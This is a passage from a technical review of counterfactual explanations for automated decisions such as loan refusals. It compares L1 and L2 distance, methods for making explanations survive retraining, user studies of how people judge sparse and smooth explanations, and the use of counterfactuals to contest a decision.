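| Method | L2 distance | Outliers | Features changed | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest real case | 0.61 | 15% | 3.85 | 0.54 |
| Gradient search | 0.89 | 75% | 5.00 | 0.99 |
| Live regions | 0.48 | 20% | 4.10 | 14.88 |
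| Live regions, LOF limit | 0.54 | 10% | 4.45 | 20.24 |
| Live regions, LOF limit, at most two changes | 0.56 | 15% | 2.00 | 24.89 |

The LOF limit added about 12% to the distance and halved the share of outliers, but with 20 people that meant a drop from four to two. Some outliers remained because the limit used one neighbour, while the software used to count outliers uses 20 by default. The same software classed 15% of the real cases as outliers, so an outlier is not necessarily an impossible person. On the FICO and German data, searching live regions produced no outliers even without the limit.

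The experiment doesn't show how unrealistic the true nearest counterfactuals were. The full integer program ran out of time on every dataset, and on the larger networks it returned nothing.

Tsiourvas and colleagues also offer a proof that the chance of missing the best live region falls exponentially as m grows, but the proof treats events that share the same regions as independent when it multiplies their probabilities. Their tests with different values of m are better evidence. Raising m from 5 to 20 usually changed the average distance little or not at all. The largest improvement was on FICO with the LOF limit and at most two changes, where the distance fell from 0.74 to 0.66.

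### Boundary distance and local support

A search within a limited distance may find no input that changes the decision, or may find one only in a region with few real cases. Gemou, Gamba and colleagues studied both problems in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (June 2026). They trained a linear classifier on embeddings, the lists of numbers that pretrained networks produce from images or text.

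For each input, they estimated the L2 distance to the decision boundary and measured the L2 distance to the 20th-nearest example of the target class. The second distance is small where the data support that class well. They then ran a gradient search within a fixed distance of the input and counted it as a success if the predicted class changed. They also measured the share of these changes that ended in regions with enough real examples of the target class, and this share closely tracked the overall success rate.

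Boundary distance predicted the search's success much better than accuracy did, and adding local support improved the prediction further. On handwritten digits, two networks differed by about one percentage point in accuracy but by 65 points in how often the search succeeded. Part of this gap may arise because the search used the same maximum distance for both networks, while their embeddings may be on different scales.

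In two examples, Gemou and colleagues added a term that pulls the search towards real examples of the target class. With this term, the search changed an 8 into a 3, which it had failed to do before, and the result's distance from the nearest real 3 fell from 11.32 to 6.06. They also adjusted the step size and the maximum distance, so the added term may not be the only cause. The counterfactuals are points in embedding space, which people can't read as a list of changes, so they showed the nearest real image instead.

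### A margin for falling short

A nearest counterfactual lies on the decision boundary, so falling even slightly short of it leaves the decision unchanged. A loan applicant who needs a balance of $30,000 but has $29,990 scores −$50, and the bank refuses again. This matters to someone who plans to act on the explanation. Someone who only wants to know why the bank refused last month should get the exact boundary point, and that explanation stays true even if the model later changes.

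For a linear model, the margin depends on the dual norm ‖w‖*, the most that one unit of change can alter the score. If the applicant may miss the target by a distance of up to η, the score can fall by up to η‖w‖*. The counterfactual must therefore gain r + η‖w‖* rather than r, which takes a distance of

(r + η‖w‖*)/‖w‖* = r/‖w‖* + η.

Protecting against a miss of size η adds exactly η to the distance, whichever norm is used for both. For w = (3, 4), r = 10 and η = 0.5, the L1 counterfactual moves from (0, 2.5) to (0, 3), and the L2 counterfactual from (1.2, 1.6) to (1.5, 2).

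People may also miss the target value of each feature they try to change. If they miss by up to 0.1 per feature, the score can fall by 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 0.7 for the L2 counterfactual, but by only 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 for the L1 counterfactual, because it changes one feature. L1 loses this advantage if the unchanged features can drift too.

In a ReLU network, the weights may be larger in a neighbouring region, so a margin based on the local weights can be too small. A margin based on the fastest rate at which the score can change anywhere within η of the counterfactual is large enough.

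### When the weights change

Retraining also changes the weights. Suppose r = 10 and the weights move from (3.9, 4) to (4.1, 4):

| Nearest under | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | (0, 2.5) | (2.44, 0) |
| L2 | (1.25, 1.28) | (1.25, 1.22) |

The L1 explanation switches from one feature to the other, while the L2 explanation hardly changes. Using L1, a bank would tell one applicant to save more and a similar applicant to earn more.

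However, both old answers still work with the new weights. The L1 answer, (0, 2.5), gains exactly 10, and the L2 answer gains 10.25. An explanation can therefore be unstable but still valid. If the weights move in the opposite direction, both old answers fail, because the L1 answer gains only 9.51 and the L2 answer only 9.75.

The L1-nearest counterfactual has the smaller worst-case loss when the weights change. If each weight can change by at most ε, the score gain from a change δ can fall by at most ε‖δ‖₁, and the L1-nearest counterfactual has the smallest possible ‖δ‖₁. For w = (3, 4) and ε = 0.1, the L1 counterfactual can lose up to 0.25 of its gain in score units, and the L2 counterfactual up to 0.28. The query's own score may also shift, but by the same amount for both counterfactuals.

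If the weights change randomly instead, L2 has the advantage. When the changes are independent and each has a standard deviation of σ, the gain has a standard deviation of σ‖δ‖₂, which is 2.5σ for the L1 answer and 2σ for the L2 answer. Which distance is safer therefore depends on how retraining changes the model.

### When the query changes

Two similar applicants may also get very different counterfactuals from the same model. In *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, Artelt and colleagues regard this as a kind of unfairness, especially if one applicant has to do far more than the other. They prove that if two queries are at most ε apart, the distance between their nearest counterfactuals is at most 2ε plus twice the distance from the first query to its counterfactual. The bound holds for any model but is loose.

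Artelt and colleagues show that, for a linear model under L2, adding random noise with a variance of 1 to each of d features makes the expected squared distance between the old and new counterfactuals exactly d − 1. They call this a "curse of dimensionality" because the instability grows with the number of features.

This measure makes the explanations look less stable than they are. The noise moves the query by an expected squared distance of d, so the counterfactuals move slightly less than the queries. The recommended change has the same direction for both queries and differs only in size.

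The experiments show a similar pattern. Artelt and colleagues added the same kind of noise to three datasets and reported the median L1 distance between the two counterfactuals. It was 10.16 for a linear classifier on a wine dataset. The noise moves each of that dataset's 13 features by about 0.8 on average, or about 10.4 in total, so the counterfactuals moved about as far as the queries.

Artelt and colleagues also tested plausible counterfactuals, which must lie where the data are dense. These were more stable in all nine combinations of dataset and model, probably because the density condition draws both counterfactuals towards the same group of real cases. The median distance fell to 1.87 for the wine classifier but only from 53.71 to 48.78 for the same type of classifier on handwritten digits. None of the models was a neural network.

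In a ReLU network, a small change in the query can make the recommended change jump under either distance. In the two-unit network with a tie, (3, 1) and (1, 3) are equally near to the query (1, 1). Raising x₁ to 1.01 makes (3, 1) the nearest under both L1 and L2, and raising x₂ instead makes (1, 3) the nearest. L2 is more stable than L1 within a linear region, but it doesn't prevent jumps between regions.

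### Validity after retraining

Hamman and colleagues tested how often counterfactuals survive retraining. For each of the five datasets, they trained 50 new networks with the same design and different random starting weights. They also developed T-Rex:I, a method that moves a counterfactual until it seems likely to survive retraining. The table gives the share of counterfactuals that still got the desired decision from the new networks.

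| Dataset | L1-nearest | L1 with T-Rex:I | L2-nearest | L2 with T-Rex:I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 38.8% | 98.2% | 13.5% | 98.5% |
| German Credit | 58.8% | 98.0% | 26.6% | 99.2% |
| CTG | 74.6% | 100% | 19.7% | 100% |
| Taiwanese Credit | 38.4% | 96.9% | 21.1% | 96.8% |
| Adult | 80.8% | 98.4% | 50.0% | 98.2% |

L1 answers survived more often on every dataset. The worst-case argument above may be part of the reason, but the L1 answers may also have been further past the boundary. In a separate test on the German data, 57.0% of L1 answers and 32.6% of L2 answers survived when the original network had to give them a probability of at least 0.5. Raising that threshold to 0.9 gave both a larger margin, and survival rose to 79.5% for L1 and 71.0% for L2, narrowing the gap from 24.4 to 8.5 percentage points.

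The L2 results are surprisingly low. If retraining moved the boundary at random, about half the points on it should remain valid, but on HELOC only 13.5% did. A likely explanation is that searching for the closest point this particular network assigns to the desired class tends to find quirks that other networks trained on the same data don't share. The nearest counterfactual then resembles an adversarial example, even on tabular credit data.

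T-Rex:I samples 1,000 points around the counterfactual x′ and calculates a stability score, which is the average of

m(x_i) − |m(x′) − m(x_i)|,

where m is the network's probability of a yes and x_i is a sampled point. The score is high if the network is confident around x′ and its output varies little there. For example, if m(x′) is 0.7 and two samples get 0.9 and 0.5, the score is 0.5. If both samples get 0.7, it is 0.7. The method follows the gradient of this score until it passes a chosen threshold.

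On HELOC, T-Rex:I raised the average L1 distance from 0.40 to 1.02 and the L2 distance from 0.11 to 0.29, both by a factor of about 2.6. It also slightly increased the share of outliers. Hamman and colleagues don't report how many features the final counterfactuals change, but gradient steps usually change many, so a counterfactual found under L1 distance may lose its sparsity.

Real cases can also lose the desired decision when the model is retrained. On HELOC, only 51.1% of the nearest ones kept it. Choosing the nearest real case that passed the stability test raised this to 84.0%.

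The paper's probabilistic guarantee is weaker than it may seem. It applies to a version of the score that uses a limit on how fast the network's output can change, but the experiments used the formula above instead. It also assumes that the retrained networks' outputs at any input average out to the original network's output, which is hard to reconcile with the 13.5% survival rate. The guaranteed probability approaches 1 as the number of samples grows, but more sampling can't make a retrained network resemble the original. The theorem has to assume that the two networks' average outputs near the counterfactual are close.

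Some such assumption is unavoidable because, as Hamman and colleagues point out, for any counterfactual someone could design a new model that is almost identical to the old one but gives that point a different decision.

### PROPLACE

Jiang, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Robust and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks via Robust Optimisation*, limit how much the network can change instead. Their method, PROPLACE, finds the closest counterfactual that stays valid for every network whose weights and constants each differ from the original's by at most a set amount. There are infinitely many such networks, so the method builds up a short list of the ones that matter:

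1. Start with only the original network on the list.
2. Find the closest counterfactual that is valid for every network on the list.
3. Find the permitted network that gives this counterfactual the lowest score.
4. If that score still means yes, stop. Otherwise, add the network to the list and return to step 2.

Steps 2 and 3 are both mixed-integer programs. In step 3, both the weights and the units' outputs are unknown. But a ReLU unit's output is never negative, so the effect of changing a weight lies between two fixed multiples of that output, and linear constraints can express this.

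The linear model with w = (3, 4) and r = 10 illustrates the loop when each weight can change by up to 0.1 and r stays fixed. Step 2 first gives the L1 answer (0, 2.5). The worst permitted change lowers the second weight to 3.9, which reduces the gain to 9.75, below r. The next answer is (0, 2.56), which gains 10 even in the worst case, so the loop stops. The L1 distance has grown by 2.6%. Under L2, the same loop ends at (1.23, 1.65), and the distance has grown by 2.9%.

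PROPLACE first finds the k nearest real cases that keep the desired decision under every permitted change, then requires the counterfactual to be a weighted average of these cases and the query. If the training data contain at least one such case, a valid answer always exists. Restricting the answer to these averages makes it more likely to be realistic but doesn't guarantee it, because a weighted average can fall in a gap between two groups of people.

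Jiang and colleagues prove that the loop ends, but their upper bound on the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of features, so it isn't useful for estimating how long the loop takes in practice.

The PROPLACE evaluation used L1 distance and 50 queries from each of four datasets. It also used 20 new networks per dataset, ten trained on twice as much data and ten on 99% of the original data. MILP-R, an earlier method from the same group, repeats an integer program with different settings until the answer passes a robustness test. The local outlier factor (LOF) here is the raw value, so 1 is good and values above 1.5 suggest an outlier.

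| Method | Adult: L1 distance | Adult: LOF | Adult: still valid | HELOC: L1 distance | HELOC: LOF | HELOC: still valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' search | 0.175 | 1.59 | 89% | 0.045 | 1.16 | 49% |
| MILP-R | 0.024 | 1.69 | 100% | 0.044 | 2.48 | 100% |
| PROPLACE | 0.046 | 1.22 | 100% | 0.057 | 1.04 | 100% |

PROPLACE's answers were also valid for all the retrained networks on the other two datasets. They were more typical than MILP-R's, but 30% further away on HELOC and almost twice as far away on Adult. On the other two datasets, they were slightly closer.

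Jiang and colleagues tuned every method for validity after retraining. On both datasets in the table, MILP-R found counterfactuals that were closer and more robust than those from Wachter and colleagues' search, so that search can't be used to measure how much extra distance robustness requires.

PROPLACE's formal guarantee covers only small updates, such as fine-tuning that keeps every weight close to its old value. It doesn't cover these retrained networks, because Jiang and colleagues changed the random seed, and a network trained from different starting weights can end up with very different weights even if it makes almost the same decisions. Hamman and colleagues criticise limits on weight changes for this reason. The perfect survival rate is good experimental evidence for PROPLACE, but it doesn't follow from the proof.

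More recent evidence suggests that even a partial update to a network can affect its counterfactuals. Gemou and colleagues kept the embeddings fixed and retrained only the final linear classifier from different starting weights. Accuracy stayed fairly steady, but the share of inputs for which the search found a counterfactual varied substantially. Stronger regularisation, which penalises large weights, also moved the boundary. Where the boundary lay further from the data, the search succeeded less often, again with little change in accuracy. A bank that checks only accuracy before replacing a model could therefore miss that its earlier advice no longer works. It would have to run the counterfactuals it has already issued through the new model to find out.

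## What people make of sparse and smooth explanations

A counterfactual that survives retraining must still make sense to the person who receives it. L1 tends to give short lists of changes and L2 long lists of small ones, but the algebra doesn't determine which kind people understand better or would rather act on. Researchers have made psychological arguments for both kinds and have only recently begun to test them on people.

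### The psychological arguments

A sparse counterfactual fits in a short sentence, such as "You would have got the loan with $5,000 more in the bank", which is easy to read and remember. A counterfactual that changes ten features gives the reader ten old values and ten new ones to compare, and people can keep only a few items in mind at once. *RecourseBench* (2026), a framework for comparing recourse methods, states the usual view that changes to fewer features are "cognitively and operationally simpler".

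Supporters of sparsity also appeal to the way people explain things to one another. *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse* (Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima, 2024) traces this argument to a 2019 review by Tim Miller, which emphasised that people prefer simple explanations with few causes. But features don't quite correspond to causes, since changing one feature, such as job position, may take years and many separate steps, while a single decision to move house can change several features at once.

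The argument for small, spread-out changes is that they don't require a large change in any one feature. An applicant may be able to save a little more and borrow a little less, but not double their income. If each further step in the same feature is harder than the last, as squared L2 distance assumes, spreading the change across features also reduces the total effort.

There is some evidence that people don't always prefer the counterfactual that changes the fewest features. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, describe an earlier study in which participants judged the concreteness, relevance and coherence of counterfactuals of different lengths. The participants seemed to prefer those with three or four changed features.

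### What people accept and what they would do

Nobody seems to have shown people the L1-nearest and L2-nearest counterfactuals for the same decision and compared their reactions. Tominaga and colleagues came closest, in an experiment that varied both the number of changed features and the L1 distance.

In one study, 362 Japanese workers imagined applying for a car loan worth a third of their annual income. They submitted 16 facts about themselves, such as education, job position and working hours. Two weeks later, each received a rejection and five plans for getting the loan. Each plan compared the participant's profile with another from a pool of 4,057 profiles. One plan had as few changes as possible, one had the smallest L1 distance, and the other three were random. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether each plan was a reasonable explanation for the rejection and whether they would carry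 it out.

Neither the number of changes nor the L1 distance was significantly related to how reasonable people found the explanation (p = 1.00 and p = 0.35). People were most willing to act on the smallest changes, and their willingness fell as either measure grew, then levelled off. One participant, whose plan only required longer working hours, would "do it in a heartbeat". Another, with 12 changes to make, complained of "too many items to clear".

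Some participants also found small changes hard to believe. When the only difference was a university degree instead of a junior college degree, one asked, "That's it?" Another accepted a plan with ten changes, including a doctorate, explaining, "Because I realize how much I'm not enough".

The doubters had good reason: every application failed because of income, since the experiment's hidden rule rejected any loan above a quarter of the applicant's income. Tominaga and colleagues left income out of the plans because otherwise every plan would have had to change it. The listed changes therefore never addressed the real reason for rejection, and the result is weak evidence of how people judge true explanations. The ratings of willingness to act suffer less from this problem, since each plan was still presented as a way to get approved. *Evaluation Functions of Algorithmic Recourse Incorporating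 Feature Selection* (Ito, Tominaga and Kurashima, 2025), a follow-up, proposes a new objective that selects features by their relevance to the decision.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of the number of changes from the effect of their total size. Each feature adds at most 1 to the scaled L1 distance, so a plan with a distance of 8 must change at least eight features. Each statistical model included only one of the two measures, and none included L2.

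Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, tried a similar task in November with 14 language models in place of human participants. The models rated 200 plans for 39 rejected applicants. In all 14, a smaller L1 distance correlated with greater willingness to act (rank correlations from 0.15 to 0.76). The direction matches the human result, but a rank correlation can't show whether willingness levels off. These ratings also aren't new evidence about people, and Kenny and colleagues don't expect such simulations to replace user studies.

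### Automated measures and users' ratings

Developers usually compare counterfactual methods with automated measures. In March 2026, *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* reported a test of whether these measures agree with people's ratings. The 167 participants rated 85 counterfactuals from three datasets: 30 about whether a mushroom is edible, 30 about obesity and 25 about heart disease. Each participant saw 12, with the changed features highlighted, and rated their accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and how satisfying they were. The researchers averaged these ratings into a quality score and compared the ratings with seven measures:

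- the number of changed features
- the L1 distance from the query
- the average distance to the five nearest training examples
- diversity, or how independent the changed features are of one another
- how strongly two different models assign the counterfactual to the desired class
- a trust score, which is higher when the counterfactual is closer to examples of its new class than to those of any other
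- completeness, or how much of the importance of the model's top five features belongs to features that changed.

Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score correlated significantly with the quality score (r = 0.31). The other six correlations were between −0.1 and 0.1.

The results conflicted across datasets. In the mushroom dataset, the number of changes, L1 distance, diversity and distance to the training data correlated negatively with several ratings (−0.38 to −0.64). The researchers take this to mean that users preferred fewer and smaller changes. In the obesity dataset, diversity, completeness and the trust score had positive correlations (0.37 to 0.52), which the researchers interpret as a preference for fuller explanations. They found no significant correlations in the heart disease dataset.

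These interpretations may be backwards. On the rating scale, 1 meant "definitely yes" and 4 meant "definitely no", and the paper doesn't mention reversing it. If the researchers used the raw numbers, a negative correlation means that mushroom explanations with more changes got better ratings. The results for the datasets conflict under either reading.

With at most 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could reliably detect only large correlations (about 0.5 or more). It also tested 126 correlations within the datasets, of which about six would look significant by chance. All the counterfactuals came from one method, which limited how much the number of changes and the L1 distance could vary.

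Combining the measures didn't help much. The researchers tried all 127 combinations with several kinds of prediction model, and even the best kind, on average, predicted the ratings worse than always guessing the mean rating. So a developer who reduces the L1 distance or the number of changes can't assume that users will like the explanations more.

### Whose weights?

One possible reason for such mixed results is that people find different things hard to change. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, studied this with imaginary loan refusals. The applications had five features: income, credit score, employment type, education and loan amount. Raw proximity was L1 distance with each change divided by the feature's range. Weighted proximity was

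w₁|δ₁|/R₁ + … + w₅|δ₅|/R₅,

where δ_i is the change to feature i, R_i is its range and w_i is how hard it is to change.

In a pilot, 20 people each judged 20 refusals, with two counterfactuals for each. One was nearer under raw proximity, which treats all features as equally hard to change, and the other was nearer under weighted proximity, which used the researchers' weights for how hard each change is. Participants preferred the second only 36% of the time. Their comments suggest that they disagreed with the weights. One participant, for example, would rather move from a private to a government job than borrow less.

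In the main study, 41 people completed two interviews of about an hour each. On the first day, they chose between two counterfactuals in each of 25 refusals. From these choices, the researchers estimated each person's own weights, using a method that Rawal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Learning Recourse Costs from Pairwise Feature Comparisons*, had tested only in simulation. It gives each feature a strength β. The probability that the person would rather change feature i than feature j is

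exp(β_i)/(exp(β_i) + exp(β_j)),

and the weight of feature i is −β_i. Features that people readily change get high strengths and low weights.

This formula doesn't fully determine the weights, because strengths of −2 and −1 give the same probabilities as −11 and −10. The first pair makes one feature twice as hard to change as the other, while the second makes it only 10% harder. The program has to fix a reference point, and that choice can affect which counterfactual counts as nearest.

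On the second day, each participant saw 15 new pairs of counterfactuals. In each pair, one was nearer by raw distance and the other was nearer under the participant's own weights. Participants chose the latter 80.2% of the time, and 31 of the 41 did so in at least 70% of their pairs. This is the study's strongest result because it covers about 615 choices.

The interviewers also looked for limits. If a participant accepted an income rise from $5,000 to $5,500 a month, the interviewer tried $6,000, then $6,500, until the participant switched to the other option or refused both. One participant couldn't imagine a rise of more than 20% without changing jobs. Choudhury and colleagues combined limits and weights in a two-stage model of how people choose. In this model, people first discard any counterfactual that exceeds one of their limits, then select the nearest remaining one, with distance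 measured using their own weights.

Choudhury and colleagues report that this model predicted choices with 84.37% accuracy, or 27 out of 32. The other 337 scenarios had at most one acceptable option, so the weights played no role in them. With 32 choices, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 93%. Choudhury and colleagues built the model from the same data, and they warn that the accuracy figure may partly reflect overfitting.

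Participants showed no preference for round numbers. They chose the rounded version, such as an income of $5,500 rather than $5,257.29, 50.6% of the time.

The weights a person gives to different changes can matter more than the choice between L1 and L2. In the loan example from the first section, the applicant needs a raise of $25,000, an extra $5,000 in savings, or a mix of the two. The table shows the nearest counterfactual for applicants who find saving harder or easier.

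| Saving $1 is as hard as a raise of | Nearest under weighted L1 | Nearest under weighted L2 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $5,000 saved | $962 raise and $4,808 saved |
| $5 | a tie between all the mixtures | $12,500 raise and $2,500 saved |
| $10 | $25,000 raise | $20,000 raise and $1,000 saved |

Under both L1 and L2 distance, the nearest counterfactual mainly involves saving more for the first applicant and getting a raise for the last. A bank that used the first applicant's weights to advise the last applicant would give poor advice under either distance.

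Weighting the features doesn't settle the choice between L1 and L2, however. Choudhury and colleagues' weighted measure is a form of L1, and they didn't compare it with a weighted L2. A direct test would offer people a choice between changing one feature by 0.4 of its range and changing two equally hard features by 0.2 each. These options are equally far away under L1, but the two-feature change is nearer under L2, at 0.28 against 0.4. If people preferred the single change, that would suggest that each extra feature adds a burden of its own.

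The limits that participants described support spreading changes out only when a single change would exceed a limit. For example, in the linear model with weights of 3 and 4 and a shortfall of 10, a person who won't change either feature by more than 2 would reject the L1 answer, (0, 2.5), but accept the L2 answer, (1.2, 1.6). L1 with a cap of 2 on each change gives (0.67, 2), which this person would also accept. A lender could therefore ask applicants for their limits and still use L1.

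Evidence from other work on personal costs is thinner. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) introduced a method that learns a user's costs from a few questions, but noted that it had not yet been tested with real users. Such tests are difficult because it is hard to make volunteers feel that a machine has really treated them unfairly. In *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users With Uncertain Cost Functions* (2021), human annotators played 100 invented users with stated preferences. They judged 60% of the recommendations reasonable when the method accounted for uncertain preferences, compared with 33% for the strongest competing method. Because the annotators applied preferences they had read, the study doesn't show whether a method can discover people's own preferences.

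Asking each applicant dozens of questions may also be impractical. Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues (2026) benchmarked cost measures in *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse* and found that methods based on pairwise choices performed best, but only with additional labels from language models. Those labels may reflect what a typical person finds hard rather than what a particular applicant does. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) gives each user individual constraints on what can change, but still measures cost with ordinary L2 "due to its widespread use".

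### Learning from counterfactuals

People may not prefer the explanation that helps them most. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, measured how well people played an online game. Players fed a pack of aliens up to six leaves from each of five plants, and a model determined whether the pack grew or shrank. After every second round, players saw counterfactuals showing what they should have fed the aliens. One group got the closest counterfactuals, while the other got "plausible" ones from the model's training data, which differed more from the players' choices.

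The researchers recruited 100 people and kept 74 after checks for careless play. By the twelfth and last round, the group given the closest counterfactuals had packs 1.10 standard deviations larger than the group given plausible ones, though the researchers had expected the plausible ones to work better. They also report a difference of 0.69 standard deviations in round 11, but its p-value appears not to be corrected for comparing 12 rounds. The corrected value would be about 0.14, so only the last round gives strong evidence.

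The two groups gave the explanations similar ratings for helpfulness and usability and were about equally good at naming the plants that mattered, so a survey alone would not have shown the benefit of the closest counterfactuals.

This result is only indirectly relevant to L1 and L2, because it supports keeping counterfactuals close to the query, which both distances do. Players also had no way to judge which diets in the game were realistic. Bank customers know which incomes and savings are realistic, so plausible counterfactuals might help them more.

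Warren and colleagues tested understanding with a more familiar task. Their 127 participants predicted whether an app would classify someone as over the alcohol limit for driving, from the person's sex, weight, drinks, drinking time and whether their stomach was full. During 40 practice cases, one group saw counterfactuals, such as that John would have been under the limit after three units of alcohol rather than four. A second group saw a cause ("because he drank 4 units"), and a control group saw only the result. All three groups then judged 40 new cases without help.

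Over both phases, participants' accuracy was 63.6% with counterfactuals, 61.4% with causal explanations and 59.0% in the control group. Only the difference between counterfactuals and the control group was significant. Warren and colleagues report an effect size of 0.22 for this difference, but their standard deviations imply about 0.6. People trusted counterfactuals much more than causal explanations and found them more satisfying, though accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two groups.

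Participants improved between the two phases on questions about categories (sex and stomach fullness) but not on questions about numbers (drinks, weight and time). This happened whichever explanation they saw, so counterfactuals didn't cause it. The number of possible values may matter more than the type of feature, since the cases included 60 different drinking times but only two sexes. Choudhury and colleagues report that a 2023 follow-up by Warren, Byrne and Keane, with over 330 participants, found purely categorical changes easier to interpret than mixed ones.

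Every counterfactual in the 2022 experiment changed exactly one feature, so the experiment doesn't compare sparse explanations with smooth ones. It does suggest that the number of changed features is a crude measure of how difficult an explanation is. An explanation that changes two categories could be easier to learn from than one that changes a single number.

### Images

In all these experiments, the features had names that participants could understand. Pixels have no such names, so the psychological case for changing few features doesn't carry over to images. "This pixel would have had to be brighter" is as sparse as an explanation can be, but it explains very little. An L2 change may be too faint to see. People notice strokes, patches and shapes, so a viewer sees the thickening of one stroke in a handwritten digit as a single change, even though it can alter dozens of pixels.

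Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* that a distance for images should reflect both which pixels change and by how much. They start with a scan that a classifier labels healthy and find a similar one that it labels diseased. Their method then picks a small patch of the healthy scan and moves its pixels towards values responsible for the "diseased" label. If no such change works, it tries a larger patch. The result is sparse in that it affects only one area, though many pixels in that area change.

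Kelly and colleagues evaluated the results with L1, L2 and two measures of visual similarity. One of these, LPIPS, matches human perception best, but it comes from a neural network that is hard to interpret, so they used L2 to find a similar scan. On 560 brain scans, the better version of their method changed the decision within a modest LPIPS distance in 85% of cases, while two methods that generate new images usually made much larger changes.

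If altering a small patch with no sign of a tumour changes the classifier's decision, a doctor who sees this learns something about the classifier's weaknesses. Kelly and colleagues intend the images to be used this way, but they have not yet tested whether clinicians find them helpful.

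## Using a counterfactual to contest a decision

A refused loan applicant may try to show that the bank had a wrong figure, argue that the bank's rule is unfair, or accept the refusal and return with a stronger application. Each goal calls for its own distance measure and its own list of features that may change.

### Finding a wrong entry

As noted earlier, the L1-nearest counterfactual gives the likeliest errors in a record if errors follow a Laplace distribution, which Wachter and colleagues call a sensible model, and the L2-nearest one does if they follow a normal distribution. The proof takes only a few lines. Suppose the record x differs from the true values x′ by an error e_j = x_j − x′_j in each feature, and that these errors are independent. If each follows a Laplace distribution with typical size b_j, the probability density of the whole set of errors is proportional to

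exp(−|e₁|/b₁) × … × exp(−|e_n|/b_n) = exp(−(|e₁|/b₁ + … + |e_n|/b_n)).

The applicant suspects that the true values would have earned a loan. Among all inputs that the model approves, the one with the highest density is the one with the smallest sum of |x_j − x′_j|/b_j. That is the L1-nearest counterfactual, with each feature divided by its typical error. If the errors instead follow normal distributions with standard deviations σ_j, the density is proportional to

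exp(−½(e₁²/σ₁² + … + e_n²/σ_n²)),

and the same reasoning leads to the L2-nearest counterfactual, with each feature divided by σ_j.

The loan model from the first section computes salary + 5 × balance − $225,000, and the refused applicant has a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000. Suppose a typical error is $10,000 for salaries, which applicants type in themselves, and $1,000 for balances.

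| Distribution of errors | Likeliest true salary | Likeliest true balance |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace | $100,000 | $25,000 |
| Normal | $95,000 | $26,000 |

Under the Laplace distribution, a salary recorded $25,000 too low is about 12 times as likely as a balance recorded $5,000 too low, so the applicant should check the payslips first. Under L1 distance in unscaled dollars, the applicant would have checked the balance first, because $5,000 is the smaller change.

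Neither Laplace nor Gaussian errors describe real records well, because most entries are exactly right. Suppose each entry has a 2% chance of being wrong. Each additional wrong entry then makes an explanation at least 49 times less likely, even before accounting for the size of the error. Taking logarithms turns this into a fixed penalty of at least 3.89 per changed feature. With Laplace errors, the most likely explanation minimises scaled L1 distance plus a penalty for each change. COGS uses an objective of this form.

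If errors are normal, the most likely explanation minimises half the squared L2 distance plus the same kind of penalty for each changed feature. In the example, half the squared distance is 2.5 for the two-feature counterfactual and 3.125 for a salary error alone. Changing the second feature reduces this by only 0.625 but adds a penalty of at least 3.9, so a single wrong salary is still more likely. The case for a short list of changes when checking records depends more on mistakes being rare than on errors following a Laplace distribution.

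Errors in different entries may also not be independent. If a lender mixes up the files of two people with the same name, many entries will be wrong at once, and a sparse counterfactual will point the applicant to only one of them. A missing digit is an easy mistake, but it produces a large error, which counts as unlikely under any distance.

The counterfactual also gives the smallest error that could account for the refusal, but the counterfactual value is not the best estimate of the true value. If the recorded salary is too low by at least $25,000 and errors follow the Laplace distribution above, the average error is $35,000. The applicant should therefore check whether the true salary is $100,000 or more, not just whether it is exactly $100,000.

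An applicant contesting a decision would probably find a list with one threshold per feature, such as "a salary of at least $100,000, or a balance of at least $30,000, would have been enough", more useful than a single nearest point. The applicant could compare each threshold with a document. The search should also allow date of birth to change, even though applicants can't change their age, because a clerk may have mistyped the date.

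A list of the data entries that most affected a decision would fill a gap that Wachter and colleagues found in EU data protection law. People have a right to correct inaccurate data, but the company doesn't have to tell them which entries mattered most, so someone with a large file might have to check tens of thousands of items.

### Challenging the rule

If every entry is right, the applicant may still object to the rule itself. A single counterfactual is poor evidence for this, because it can leave out a feature that decided the case. Suppose the bank's model also penalises people who live in a particular district:

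score = salary + 5 × balance − 30,000 × district − 195,000,

where district is 1 for people who live there and 0 for everyone else. The applicant lives there and scores −$25,000, as before. Someone with the same salary and balance who lives elsewhere scores $5,000 and gets the loan.

Suppose the bank measures distance by dividing changes in salary by $20,000 and changes in balance by $10,000, and counting a change of district as 1. The L1-nearest counterfactual adds $5,000 to the balance, at distance 0.5. The L2-nearest one adds about $3,450 to the salary and $4,310 to the balance, at distance 0.46. Neither changes the district, although changing it alone would have reversed the decision.

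To find this out, the applicant has to ask the narrower question of whether the decision would have changed if only the district had been different. The allowed set then contains a single alternative, so the choice between L1 and L2 doesn't matter. Wachter and colleagues contrast their approach with a 2017 proposal by Kusner and colleagues, under which a decision counts as fair only if it would have stayed the same had the person belonged to a different race or sex.

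Even the narrower question can miss discrimination. If the model uses district but not ethnicity, changing only the applicant's ethnicity leaves the score unchanged, no matter how closely district and ethnicity are related. Kusner and colleagues address this with a causal model, in which features influenced by race or sex change too. Wachter and colleagues doubt that explanations of individual decisions can enforce fairness, and expect large-scale statistical analysis to be the best tool for uncovering systematic bias.

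The value of a counterfactual also depends on who reconsiders the case. Wachter and colleagues describe four possible procedures under EU law:

- A person makes a new decision and ignores the algorithm.
- A person makes a new decision with the algorithm's help.
- A person checks the data and the processing, and the algorithm then decides again.
- The algorithm decides again without any human involvement.

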